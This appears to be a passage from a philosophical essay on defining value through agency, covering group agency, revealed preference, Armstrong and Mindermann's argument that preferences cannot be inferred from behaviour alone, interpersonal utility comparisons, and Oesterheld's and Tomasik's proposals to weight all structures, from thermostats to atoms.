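Alma, Bram and Cleo are the directors of a firm that may build a warehouse. They agree that the firm should build it if demand will grow and the site is sound, and not otherwise.

| | Will demand grow? | Is the site sound? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | yes | yes | yes |
| Bram | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

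If the board votes on each reason and on whether to build, the firm accepts both reasons for building but is also committed to not building. Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss such cases in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that to keep its views consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, so we can't always infer its view on a question from its members' views on that question. If this board votes only on the reasons and acts on the result, the firm intends to build, although two of its three directors are against it.

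Let X stand for not building and Y for building. Each director has a weight of 1, and if the firm also counts as an agent, it has a weight of 2.

| Agents counted | For X | For Y |
|---|---|---|
| The three directors | 2 | 1 |
| The firm alone | 0 | 2 |
| The directors and the firm | 2 | 3 |

X wins by 2 to 1 if only people count, but Y wins by 3 to 2 if the firm counts too. The three directors' beliefs and wishes are the same in every row. Any weight above 1 for the firm would reverse the result.

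One could object that the household with the dog only repeated what most of its members wanted. That objection is less convincing for the firm, which wants something that most of its directors don't. Someone could still say that the firm's wish comes entirely from the directors' votes, so counting it counts those votes twice. A defender of the firm might answer that the woman's wish for a taxi also comes entirely from the activity of her neurons.

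List and Pettit have a better reason for leaving the firm out of the sum. They accept that groups can be agents, but hold that something is good only if it is good for individual human beings or other sentient creatures. The firm could then sign contracts and be blamed for breaking them, yet have zero weight in the sum. This seems right about firms, but it means that value is no longer defined by agency alone, because who counts now depends on sentience.

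Those who prefer to define value by agency need to know when a group is itself an agent and when it is only several agents in the same place. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit says he has no satisfactory answer. In practice, he asks whether it is useful to take the intentional stance towards the group. He wants a theory that treats a whole and its parts as the same type of mathematical object, so that it could describe conflicts between levels, such as a whole gaining agency while its parts lose it. He thinks Cartesian frames come close, but that they represent actions better than beliefs or goals.

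A reviewer of Kulveit's essay proposes a simple test, which credits an agent with intent if some combination of beliefs and desires would make its decision the single best one. Two players can each put down heads, put down tails or flip a coin, and both flip. Each player passes the test individually. If she wants the coins to differ and believes the other player will match any definite choice, flipping gives her a chance of 1/2 and a definite choice gives her none. But the pair fails the test when treated as one agent, because it could have chosen any of the four results for certain. Flipping both coins is worth the average of the four, and at least one result must be worth as much as that average, so flipping both can't be the single best decision.

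The test excludes some groups, but not many. If the two players had each put down heads, the pair would pass, and so would two strangers in different towns. The reviewer calls the model extremely simplistic, and a usable version would presumably need a condition on how members influence one another. The firm would satisfy any reasonable condition of that kind, since its directors meet, vote and carry out the result.

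Kulveit also mentions that a corporation may aim to make its employees more loyal. If the firm succeeded with Bram and Cleo, all three directors would want the warehouse, and Y would win even if only people were counted. Alma could win more quickly by registering a company with herself as its only director. If companies have a weight of 2, she would beat Bram and Cleo by 3 to 2 without the firm's help.

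## How can an agent's preferences be read from its behaviour?

Suppose Ann is an agent, and making herself a drink is one of her actions. At breakfast she could have tea or coffee, and she makes tea. We would naturally conclude that she prefers tea. But an agency-based definition of value must also specify when Ann fails to get what she prefers, and how much her preference counts against Ben's if they share a pot.

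### If nobody ever chooses badly

In older economic models, people want things for the pleasure or satisfaction they bring, and their choices follow from their wants. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, the economist Paul Samuelson's theory of *revealed preference* instead takes choice as basic and treats a preference ordering as a formal representation of it. On this view, "Ann prefers tea to coffee" means that she picks tea when she could have had coffee.

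The theory rules out cyclic choices. If Ann picks ice cream over pie, pie over cake and cake over ice cream, no ranking represents her choices. But if her choices are consistent, the theory counts whatever she picks as the best thing she could have picked. As niplav points out, unless we assume that people are somewhat irrational, we can never find out which of their preferences went unfulfilled.

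Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give an example that shows the problem with a theory that reads preferences directly from choices. Ahmed wants to catch the seven o'clock train and wrongly believes that he has to leave home at six. He could leave at 6.30 and still catch it, and he would rather stay at home longer. Yet going by his choice, he prefers to leave at six. We could tell him how long the journey takes and see what he does next time. But if he then dawdles and misses the train, we have to decide whether he didn't much want to catch it or made another mistake, and the theory doesn't allow for mistakes.

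Some things can still be bad for people on this theory. A woman who hands her purse to a mugger picks the better of two options, but she would have picked not being robbed if that had been possible. So if value is defined by revealed preference, it can be bad for her that the mugger limited her options, but her choice among them can never be bad for her. This definition also leaves out preferences that no choice can express. Greaves and Lederman mention Kenneth Arrow's example of a sick person who would prefer to be well but can do nothing about it.

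The economist Amartya Sen argued that we have to distinguish preferences from choices. Modern defenders of revealed preference theory reply that they don't deny people have motives. Hédoin (2016) finds that this reply evades only part of Sen's criticism. The reply is probably good enough for an economist predicting how much tea people will buy, but a definition of value has to let us tell when a purchase was a mistake.

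### A planner and a reward

To allow for mistakes, we have to separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do this with two functions. A *reward function* R assigns a number to every action in every situation. A *planner* p takes a reward function and returns a policy π, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. An observer sees only the result,

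p(R) = π

and has to work back to p and R. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name them. They could be 3 and 4, but they could also be −3 and −4.

At least three pairs fit Ann's breakfast:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What Ann makes | Better drink for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | tea | tea |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | tea | coffee |
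| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | tea | neither |

The reward function in the first row is the one from the triviality argument, which gives 1 to whatever the agent does. The planner in the last row ignores rewards, so we could replace the two zeros with any numbers, including ones that would mean Ann loves coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann use such a planner to prove that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behaviour puts no limit on what the reward function could be.

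Watching Ann for longer won't show whether she likes tea. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Suppose someone swapped the labels on the tea and coffee tins, and Ann knew it. She will reach for the tin marked "coffee" if she likes tea and chooses well, but also if she dislikes tea and always chooses the worst drink. Orseau and colleagues could work out which balloon the triangle wanted because they assumed that agents usually make a best move towards their goal, which amounts to assuming the planner.

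The uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to do Ann a favour. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a host has no idea which pair is right. If he serves tea, she loses 2 in the worst case, where tea is worth −1 to her and coffee 1. If he tosses a coin to choose between the two, her expected loss in the worst case is 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that no policy is guaranteed to cut the worst possible loss by more than half.

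### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

An obvious reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation, and that a woman who always picks the drink she likes least is a far-fetched one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They argue as follows:

1. Every pair that fits also yields the policy, because we only have to apply the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
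2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into any of the three pairs in the table, so all three are close to the minimum length.
3. If we put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function, we get another pair that fits and is about equally long.
4. The right pair, which describes what a person wants and how she goes wrong, is probably well above the minimum.

The third step is hard to rebut, because the rule "pick the lowest" is as short as "pick the highest". Any pair of preferences and decision rule that describes Ann's behaviour perfectly has an almost equally simple counterpart that fits just as well, in which she wants the opposite and fails at everything.

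Armstrong and Mindermann offer the fourth step as a conjecture. One reason they give is that biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and this *anchoring bias* seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair would have to specify the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument, so calling a choice a bias seems to add information that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate wants from mistakes.

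These reasons are less convincing than the third step. They suggest the right pair is long, but a complete description of a person's behaviour is long too. If people's wants and biases produce what they do, the right pair might even be the shortest program for their behaviour, though its mirror image would still be about as short.

The measure also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right pair is a single symbol. Orseau and colleagues considered penalising slow programs, but that doesn't help here because a planner that ignores rewards takes hardly more time than the policy itself.

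### Assumptions about people

People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some further assumptions, which they call *normative assumptions*. One might be that people are at least weakly rational, which would rule out the Ann who always makes the drink she likes least.

Dennett would probably say that nothing could make it true that this Ann dislikes tea, because to have a desire is to be predictable as a rational agent who has it. This answers the mirror-image case well, but it doesn't settle how much irrationality to allow. If we allow none, we have to conclude that Ahmed wants to leave at six.

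Armstrong (2020) discusses in *Learning human preferences* how a computer might learn to separate preferences from biases if we labelled a few examples for it. In his optimistic scenario, the examples let the computer learn from everything people have written about their own minds. Without them, it could treat a psychology paper as more behaviour to predict rather than as information about people's minds, much as we don't take a dishonest politician's speech as a guide to what he believes.

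In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Moral feelings about purity, for instance, reuse part of the emotion of disgust. Anchoring is also formally very similar to a taste. If one person pays more for wine after seeing a high number and another pays more after seeing a sunset, it isn't obvious why only the first is making a mistake. Armstrong thinks a more intelligent computer would do no better in this scenario, because the categories of preference and bias aren't well defined.

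In a reply to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people give less weight to the future in their actions than in their stated preferences. If a smoker lights a cigarette but disapproves of doing so, a bias may explain the difference. This comparison could reduce the number of assumptions we need to infer preferences from behaviour, though Martin accepts that we would still need some.

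All these proposals rely on what we know about people. We know roughly what counts as a mistake for a smoker, but not for an ant colony, and an ant colony doesn't express approval of anything.

### From choices to numbers

Suppose we have solved this problem and know all of Ann's preferences, including her preferences between gambles. A *representation theorem* shows that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, we can represent them with numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four conditions. Ann must be able to compare any two gambles, and her preferences must be transitive. If she ranks one gamble between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good to her as the one in the middle. And if she prefers one gamble to another, she must still prefer it when we mix both with the same third gamble in the same proportions. If Ann's preferences meet all four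 conditions, she has a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

To find an agent's utility for coffee, we assign a utility of 1 to tea, her favourite drink, and 0 to water, her least favourite. We then offer her a choice between coffee for certain and a gamble that gives her tea with probability q and otherwise water. If she is indifferent when q is 0.4, coffee has a utility of 0.4.

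We could just as well have started with 5 for tea and 0 for water, in which case coffee would get 2. If U represents her preferences, so does

aU + b

for any b and any a above zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. The theorem fixes only the ratios between differences: on both of Ann's scales, the step from coffee to tea is one and a half times the step from water to coffee.

Greaves and Lederman note that Sen and John Weymark have challenged the further claim that these ratios measure how much better off Ann is. If she refuses a gamble, she may think coffee is nearly as good as tea, or she may dislike taking risks.

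Now Ann and Ben are making a pot to share. They can have only one drink, and we add up their utilities.

| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| **Sum** | 6 | **7** | 0 |
| **Sum with Ann's utilities doubled** | **11** | 9 | 0 |

As with Row's payoffs in the stag hunt, rescaling Ann's utilities doesn't change her choices, but here it changes the best drink from coffee to tea. We couldn't tell from any observation of her choices which scale is right.

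Adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't change which drink has the higher sum, because every sum rises by the same amount. But it matters for Rawls's maximin rule. In the table, coffee is better under that rule because the worse-off person gets 2 instead of 1. If we add 100 to all of Ben's utilities, Ann is always the worse-off person, and tea is better. The constant also matters for sums when different agents exist in different outcomes, since an agent whose utilities are all positive raises the total by existing. Greaves and Lederman distinguish *unit comparisons*, such as whether Ann gains more than Ben loses, from *level comparisons*, such as whether Ann is better off than Ben. Choosing a drink by the sum requires unit comparisons, and maximin requires level comparisons.

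### Giving everyone the same range

One solution is to set each person's best option to 1 and their worst to 0. Ann's utilities are then 1 for tea, 0.4 for coffee and 0 for water, and Ben's are 0.2, 1 and 0. Coffee has the higher total, 1.4 to tea's 1.2, however we scaled the original numbers. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) compares this to giving each voter one vote, and points out that otherwise the sum favours whoever's utilities are scaled up the most.

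But the result depends on which options we include. Suppose we add cocoa, which Ann likes exactly as much as water and Ben detests, with a utility of −5 on his original scale. Ben's range is now twice as wide, so tea rises from 0.2 to 0.6 for him while coffee stays at 1. Tea now beats coffee by 1.6 to 1.4, although neither of them would ever choose cocoa.

Another proposal is to give everyone's utilities the same variance across the options. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) reports an argument by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord that this gives everyone an equal chance of changing the result, under rather strong assumptions of ignorance. But it can leave one party expecting to lose from the compromise. Adding cocoa also changes the winner, as before. If we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, coffee wins 3.29 to 2.90 without cocoa, and tea wins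 2.72 to 2.38 with it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) finds a similar problem when the voters are moral theories rather than people, and suggests that it may have no solution.

Scaling each agent's preferences from 0 to 1 also gives agents an equal say even when their stakes are unequal. Ben and Ann get the same range even though Ben may care passionately about drinks while Ann hardly cares. This is fair enough in a vote between two housemates, but if a thermostat counted as an agent, the difference between the right and the wrong temperature for it would count as much as the difference between the best and the worst life for Ann.

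### Preferring to be someone else

Harsanyi's imaginative empathy suggests a different approach, which uses one person's preferences about being other people. Someone may prefer drinking tea as Ann, with Ann's tastes, to drinking coffee as Ben, with Ben's tastes. Philosophers call such preferences *extended preferences*. If someone has them about all such combinations of person and situation, and about gambles between them, the representation theorem puts Ann and Ben on a single scale.

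Greaves and Lederman think that extended preferences make sense, since people can prefer things they know to be impossible for them. The difficulty is that these preferences differ from person to person. Harsanyi argued that people's preferences would agree if we described the alternatives in enough detail, including the causes of each person's tastes. Broome replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In his example, which Greaves and Lederman borrow, Olga values understanding and Neil values money. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes than a banker with a banker's tastes, and Neil would rather be the banker. Learning what caused their values doesn't make Olga and Neil value the same things.

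Disagreement of this kind can make the comparisons go round in a circle. Suppose that Olga and Neil could each be an academic or a banker. Both agree that Olga would work at the better bank and Neil at the better university. Then:

- Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker, because Olga prefers it.
- Olga the banker is better off than Neil the banker, because everyone would rather have her job.
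- Neil the banker is better off than Neil the academic, because Neil prefers it.
- Neil the academic is better off than Olga the academic, because everyone would rather have his job.

This brings us back to Olga the academic and implies that she is better off than herself. We could avoid the circle by requiring everyone to accept each person's preferences about his or her own life. But Olga might think so little of a banker's values that she would want them frustrated if she had them. Greaves and Lederman don't think this is irrational in the ordinary sense of the word.

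They consider two stricter senses of "rational". The first requires rational people to follow the facts about who is better off, where such facts exist. Two lives would then be incomparable whenever two rational people ranked them in opposite ways. In a population the size of a country, somebody will regard education as a curse, so we could hardly ever say that one person's life was better than another's because of her education. The second requires all rational people to have the same extended preferences. That makes the theory circular, because one life is better than another if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life.

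Greaves and Lederman therefore recommend abandoning extended preferences as a basis for comparing people. They suggest either looking for a common scale in the structure of each person's ranking, as the range method does, or accepting as a basic fact that some desires are stronger than others. They don't say how to measure these strengths.

Rough comparisons may sometimes be enough. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) proposes a model in which we can compare some states of different people but not others. For the shared pot, coffee has the larger sum as long as one of Ann's units is worth less than one and a third of Ben's, so we don't need to know exactly how much her unit is worth.

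### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show how an agent's internal workings can reveal preferences that can't be read from its behaviour. Alice has a full house, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat her only if he holds two particular tens. Alice calls instead of folding, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them.

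If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. We could infer what she wants from the code, provided that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her estimate of that chance, but nobody has labelled the quantities in a human brain.

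Inspection would help most with mistakes. If we could find Ahmed's false belief about the journey, we would know that he didn't want to leave at six for its own sake. Inspection helps less with the mirror image. Programmers often write programs that minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. We say that such a program wants a low cost, not that it hates succeeding, because the rest of the program works to lower the cost. In saying so, we again assume rationality, this time about the machinery instead of the behaviour.

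Inspection doesn't fix the scale either, since a chess program plays the same moves whether it stores its scores in pawns or in hundredths of a pawn. Greaves and Lederman point out that someone who equates well-being with pleasure can compare people by the similarity of their brain states. A preference theorist might borrow this idea and treat similar brain activity as a sign of equally strong desires. That could work for Ann and Ben, but not for a firm, which has no brain.

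## Can everything be included, with weights instead of a dividing line?

Every test of agency so far needs somebody to pick out a candidate first, such as a triangle on a grid or a woman at the kerb. We could instead count every pattern in the world and weight each one by how strong the evidence is that it wants something. A stone would count for next to nothing, and nobody would have to decide whether it is an agent.

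Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, develops this approach for cellular automata. He objects that formulas like Harsanyi's take the agents and their utility functions as given, as though minds existed outside physics. His formula starts with a grid of cells and the rule that updates them.

### Utility functions as hypotheses

A *structure* is any finite set of cells at one step, together with their states. Every structure is a candidate, including a glider, half a glider, or three cells in distant parts of the grid.

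To find out what a structure wants, Oesterheld imagines that somebody chose it. "This structure has the utility function u" becomes "somebody who wanted to maximise u put this structure here at step i". He knows that there is no such person, and that a purely physical world contains no "true intentions" for us to discover. But the fiction lets him apply Bayes' rule:

P(u | str at i) = P(str at i | u) · P(u) / P(str at i)

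The terms on the right are:

- **The prior, P(u).** This is how plausible u is before we look at the structure. Oesterheld suggests Solomonoff's prior, which favours utility functions with short descriptions.
- **The likelihood, P(str at i | u).** This is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would pick this structure for these cells.
- **The denominator, P(str at i).** This is the sum of likelihood times prior over all utility functions, so the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

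Dennett's intentional stance takes us from goals to behaviour, and Oesterheld reverses it to get from a physical object to its goals.

The likelihood guards against concluding that everything wants entropy to rise just because it rises almost everywhere. The likelihoods of all the structures that could occupy the same cells must add up to 1. An agent that wanted more entropy would be content with nearly any of them, so the probability of it picking this particular one is tiny. The prior gives little weight to a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever a thing does, because that function has a long description.

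The welfare of a structure in the actual history h is a weighted sum over all utility functions:

U(str at i) = Σ P(u | str at i) · u(h)

If a utility function that gives h a 10 has probability 0.7 for a structure, and one that gives h a 0 has probability 0.3, the structure's welfare is 7. Oesterheld calls this expected utility, though there is no actual utility for it to estimate. The value of the whole history is the sum of U over every structure at every step, and the moral imperative is to maximize this total. The woman who hails a taxi is a new structure at each step, so she is counted again at every step of her life.

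The probabilities for each structure add up to 1, so even a random scatter of cells has to have some utility function. Oesterheld's solution is that "meaningless" structures should get high probabilities only for constant utility functions, which give every history the same number. The reason is that someone who didn't care what happened could have picked any structure. A constant function can't favour one history over another, so the scatter shouldn't affect how we compare them. But this works only if the constant is zero, because different histories contain different structures. If the constant were 5, a history could gain value just by containing more meaningless structures.

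### A million cells against ten

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a structure either has a certain goal, with a prior probability of 0.1, or is indifferent, with a prior probability of 0.9. An indifferent chooser picks at random, so each cell is live with probability 1/2, and any particular pattern of ten cells has probability 1/1024.

| | One live cell | Pattern of ten cells |
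|---|---|---|
| Likelihood if the chooser has the goal | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood if the chooser is indifferent | 0.5 | 1/1024 |
| Likelihood times prior, goal | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood times prior, indifference | 0.45 | about 0.0009 |
| **Probability of the goal** | **about 0.17** | **about 0.98** |

This seems about right for the two structures, since the ten-cell pattern would be a remarkable coincidence if nobody wanted it. But six live cells together outweigh the pattern. A million have a combined weight of about 167,000, so if they want the opposite of what the pattern wants and the stakes are equal, they outweigh it by about 170,000 to 1.

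The table considers each structure separately. In the full formula, all utility functions share one prior, so a million cells couldn't each have a private goal with a prior of 0.1. They could, however, share a goal, such as live cells being common.

Oesterheld himself warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories. More evidence wouldn't help much. By the same calculation, a dead cell gets a probability of about 0.02 for the goal. The formula expects 54% of cells to be live, and if that is how many are live, the average weight of a cell is

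0.54 × 0.167 + 0.46 × 0.022 = 0.1

which is the prior again. This is a general feature of Bayes' rule. If structures occur as often as the formula expects, evidence only moves weight from some of them to others. Whether meaningless structures drop out therefore depends largely on how much of the prior goes to indifference.

If we lowered the prior for the goal to one in ten million, the million live cells would have a combined weight of only 0.18. The ten-cell pattern would fall to about 0.00005, while a hundred-cell pattern with the same likelihood of 0.5 would still get almost 1. So a low enough prior can keep simple agents from outweighing complicated ones. But a world with more cells would need an even lower prior, and Solomonoff's prior wouldn't be low enough, since it gives a goal with a 20-bit description roughly one chance in a million. We would then be setting the prior to get the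 moral verdict we wanted, and no longer because such goals are implausible.

The weights don't stop overlapping structures from being counted separately either. Suppose the ten-cell pattern has 20 cells around it that make no difference to its goal. The pattern plus any selection of these cells is another structure, which also gets 0.98 for the goal because the extra cells are equally probable under both hypotheses. What looks like one agent is therefore counted over a million times in the sum. The same thing happens to the single cells, so the repeated counting doesn't favor the pattern over them.

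### Endless sums and an imaginary chooser

Nobody can compute the total, even for a simulated automaton, because it sums over all structures and all possible utility functions, and Solomonoff's prior is itself incomputable. As Oesterheld points out, this also makes it hard to check whether the formula leads to absurd verdicts, and so to assess it as a moral theory. Applying it to the real world would require knowing the state of every particle and translating the formula into the laws of physics.

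The total can also be infinite, in which case Oesterheld suggests comparing two histories term by term. If one gains 3 at every step and the other gains 2, both totals are infinite, but the first history is better because it gains 1 more at each step. However, the order of the terms can matter. Suppose one history is better by 1 for infinitely many structures and worse by 1 for infinitely many others. If we alternate gains and losses, the running total never gets above 1. If we take two gains for every loss, it grows without limit. Where no comparison works, he suggests calling the histories incomparable or about equally good.

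The formula uses only a structure's state at a single step, not its actions, so it doesn't matter whether the woman raised her arm or a friend lifted it. A preference-based definition therefore avoids one of the hardest problems in this subject, which is telling actions from events.

But the likelihood reintroduces actions. It is the probability of a choice, and the imaginary chooser needs a list of options and some idea of what each would lead to. The options are all the patterns the cells could have. But the fixed rule allows only one of them given the earlier steps, so a theorist has to say what the rest of the world would have been like with a different pattern. The theorist could keep the past the same and run the rule forward from the altered cells, or change the past too, so that the rule could have produced the new pattern.

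This is close to the dispute over whether people should choose acts for what they cause or for what they indicate. Oesterheld says specifying the likelihood seems to require solving the problem of rational choice. So the formula does need an account of action, but for one imaginary agent instead of all the real ones.

### Thinking that one's wishes have come true

Many people hold that a satisfied preference does nothing for someone who never learns of it. In a 2018 preprint, Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, adapts the formula to this view. An agent's wellbeing now depends on how far it believes its preferences to be satisfied:

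H(a at i) = Σ P(u | a at i) · E[u(h) | a]

The probabilities are the same as before. The new term, E[u(h) | a], is the value of u we would expect if we knew only the agent's physical state. Suppose Anna's main goal is to preserve the environment. She has read the statistics, visited the Arctic and talked to experts, and her brain carries traces of all this. If those traces indicate that the environment is in a bad state, she counts as unhappy under the formula. If the environment then recovered without her hearing about it, her preferences would be better satisfied, but her wellbeing wouldn't change.

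Oesterheld objects that a brain may contain information its owner can't use, and that people draw the wrong conclusions from what they know. For example, Bob has figures that imply a 0.01% chance of dying in a car crash in the next year, but he thinks he is a better driver than most and puts it at 0.0001%, so he is happier than the formula implies. The formula also gives old and new beliefs equal weight, although winning the lottery delights people at first and matters much less to them later. Oesterheld considers counting only recent changes in belief, but we would then have to know which earlier structure was the same person.

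The adapted formula also doesn't stop large numbers of simple things from outweighing complicated ones. At any given step, a live cell contributes the same amount in every history where it occurs, and there can still be a million live cells.

### From thermostats to atoms

Brian Tomasik reaches a similar position without a formula. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006), he asks whether opening the windows on a cold day violates the preference of a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees. He might give the thermostat some weight, but so little that we can generally ignore it. He thinks it would probably be better to thwart ten million thermostats than to let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds.

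His main argument is that there is no natural place to stop. Animals and people also use sensors and take actions to keep themselves stable, so we can regard them as very complicated thermostats. He accepts that we could require a minimum of thoughts, feelings or memories before a preference counts. If we don't, he finds it natural to say that the thermostat's preference matters to a tiny degree.

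In *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik extends the argument to particles. At the most abstract level, a hand pulling back from a hot stove by reflex and two protons repelling each other both fit the description "if a certain condition holds, withdraw." The reflex involves vastly more machinery, but he sees this as a difference of degree. The philosopher John Searle had used a similar case to object that if real goals don't differ in kind from apparent ones, a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the Earth, a conclusion Tomasik accepts.

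Even a tiny weight per atom can add up to a large total. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms, and there are about 10¹⁰ people. If an atom has 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's sentience, all the atoms together have as much as all the people. Even if an atom has less than that, fluctuations of empty space in the far future may outweigh intelligent life. The essay allows at most 10²⁰⁰ years for intelligent computation, but on some accounts of physics the fluctuations continue for at least 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10⁵⁶ years. Almost any weight above zero would then let them dominate. The essay also cites an argument by the physicist Sean Carroll and colleagues that such fluctuations don't occur in a universe that has settled down completely.

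### What should the weights be?

Tomasik considers several ways of weighting agents.

| Weight agents by | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| What they would pay | The richest count the most |
| Their bargaining power | Animals, babies and future people count only if someone powerful cares about them |
| Equal shares | It isn't clear what "equal" means without a common unit |
| What their brains can do | It isn't clear how steeply the weight should rise |
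| How intense their preferences are | We have to compare intensity between very different minds |
| How many moments they hold a preference for | Old people's wishes may count for more than young people's |

He is unsure how strongly brain capabilities should affect the weights, but warns that if they make no difference, plants and bacteria might dominate. He favours weighting preferences by intensity over giving everyone the same range, because a uniform range would ignore how much more some agents have at stake than others. He also thinks duration should count, so that a preference held for a billion years matters more than one held for a millisecond. Oesterheld's total already does this, because it counts an agent again at each step.

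A cut-off for small harms might stop harms to simple things from adding up, but only if it is applied after weighting. Suppose suffering runs from 0 to 10, and only suffering above 5 matters. A video game character with a weight of 0.001 dies, which is a 10 for that character. If we multiply by the weight first, we get 0.01, which is below the cut-off, so no number of these deaths matters. If we apply the cut-off first, the 10 passes and is then weighted to 0.01, so a million deaths add up to 10,000.

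In Reducing Suffering's *Do Video Game Characters Matter Morally*, Tomasik argues for applying the cut-off before multiplying by the weights. A video game character would give up almost anything to avoid being shot, if it could consider the exchange. He gives it a low weight because it is simple, not because its suffering is mild. He also asks us to imagine a future mind far richer than ours. If we multiplied by the weights first, human torture might be like a pinprick next to that mind's agony, and no number of tortured people could outweigh five seconds of it. This is a good argument for taking people seriously next to greater minds, but applying the cut-off first also removes the most convenient way to keep a vast number of trivial minds from outweighing people.

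### Objections to counting everything a little

In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Vinding agrees that we can't definitively rule out suffering in bacteria or the simplest physical processes, and that common sense is a poor guide to what can suffer. But neither point gives us a reason to choose a particular weight. At 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person each, the atoms together count as much as all of humanity, whereas at 10⁻⁹⁰ they count as a ten-billionth of one person. Nobody has evidence favouring either weight over the other.

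If we average over our uncertainty, which group appears to matter more depends on whose value we hold fixed. Suppose there is an even chance that all the atoms together matter a million times as much as all the people, or a millionth as much. If we fix the value of the people at 1, the expected value of the atoms is about 500,000, but if we fix the value of the atoms at 1, the expected value of the people is about 500,000. The Reducing Suffering essay on physics accepts this objection, known as the two-envelopes problem. It also concedes that one can invent countless other arguments in which a tiny chance of something enormous outweighs everything else, and that we should never take such arguments at face value.

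It is also unclear what we would be adding up. If particles are really ripples in fields that extend through all of space, as some physicists hold, there may be no separate particles to count. And even if an electron has preferences, we don't know what they are, whereas we at least know which temperature to provide for the thermostat. The essay says that two electrons "avoid" each other, but leaves open whether repelling and attracting forces differ morally. Any force at all might instead be a sign that a particle is dissatisfied with its present state.

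In practice Tomasik doesn't follow the sum. He suggests giving 10% of resources to clearly important suffering, such as that of higher animals, 25% to insects and similar creatures, 40% to digital minds in the far future, and 25% to the most speculative possibilities, including physics. He says this keeps him from devoting everything to neutrinos and gluons. It seems a sensible compromise, but the shares no longer depend on how many atoms there are, and somebody has to decide which kinds of thing get their own share.

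### Natural selection as a candidate

Natural selection resembles an agent more than a thermostat does. Over millions of years it has produced eyes, wings and immune systems, as if somebody had wanted organisms that leave many descendants. Yet, as niplav noted, hardly anyone thinks we owe it more copies of DNA. Anyone who proposes a definition that includes everything should be able to explain why not.

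Oesterheld's formula has trouble doing so. Natural selection is a process, not a structure, but all the living things on Earth at one moment are a structure. A random rearrangement of their atoms would almost never copy DNA, whereas somebody who wanted DNA copied might well choose something like the living world. The formula could therefore give this structure a high probability of wanting DNA copied.

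The same is true of a single body. Oesterheld deliberately treats "this is its goal" and "somebody chose it for this goal" as the same hypothesis, and a woman's body is very well suited to having children. If she doesn't want any and uses contraception, that is evidence against the hypothesis that having children is her goal, because somebody who wanted descendants would probably have chosen a different woman. But her contraception is a small part of her physical state, and most of the rest still fits the hypothesis. The formula could therefore assign her a preference for having children that she would firmly reject.

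Weighting by complexity doesn't help either, because the living world contains every brain on Earth and is more complex than any of them. Tomasik also can't easily exclude natural selection for lacking real goals, because the Reducing Suffering essay on video games denies a sharp line between selecting and pursuing a goal. When somebody decides where to go to college, inclinations towards different colleges compete in her brain and the strongest wins, which is also a kind of selection.

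Giving nature a large weight would strengthen the case for preserving wilderness, though Tomasik thinks the suffering of wild animals counts strongly against it. He imagines defenders of wilderness replying that nature itself prefers to be left alone, and they might add that this preference outweighs the suffering of quintillions of animals. He is reluctant to count companies and governments separately from the people in them, though he isn't sure this view would survive further reflection. He is more willing to count aliens who want only to compute the digits of pi, even if they aren't conscious. He suggests this may be because he finds it easier to imagine being the alien, but that isn't a reason to think the alien has preferences and the company doesn't.

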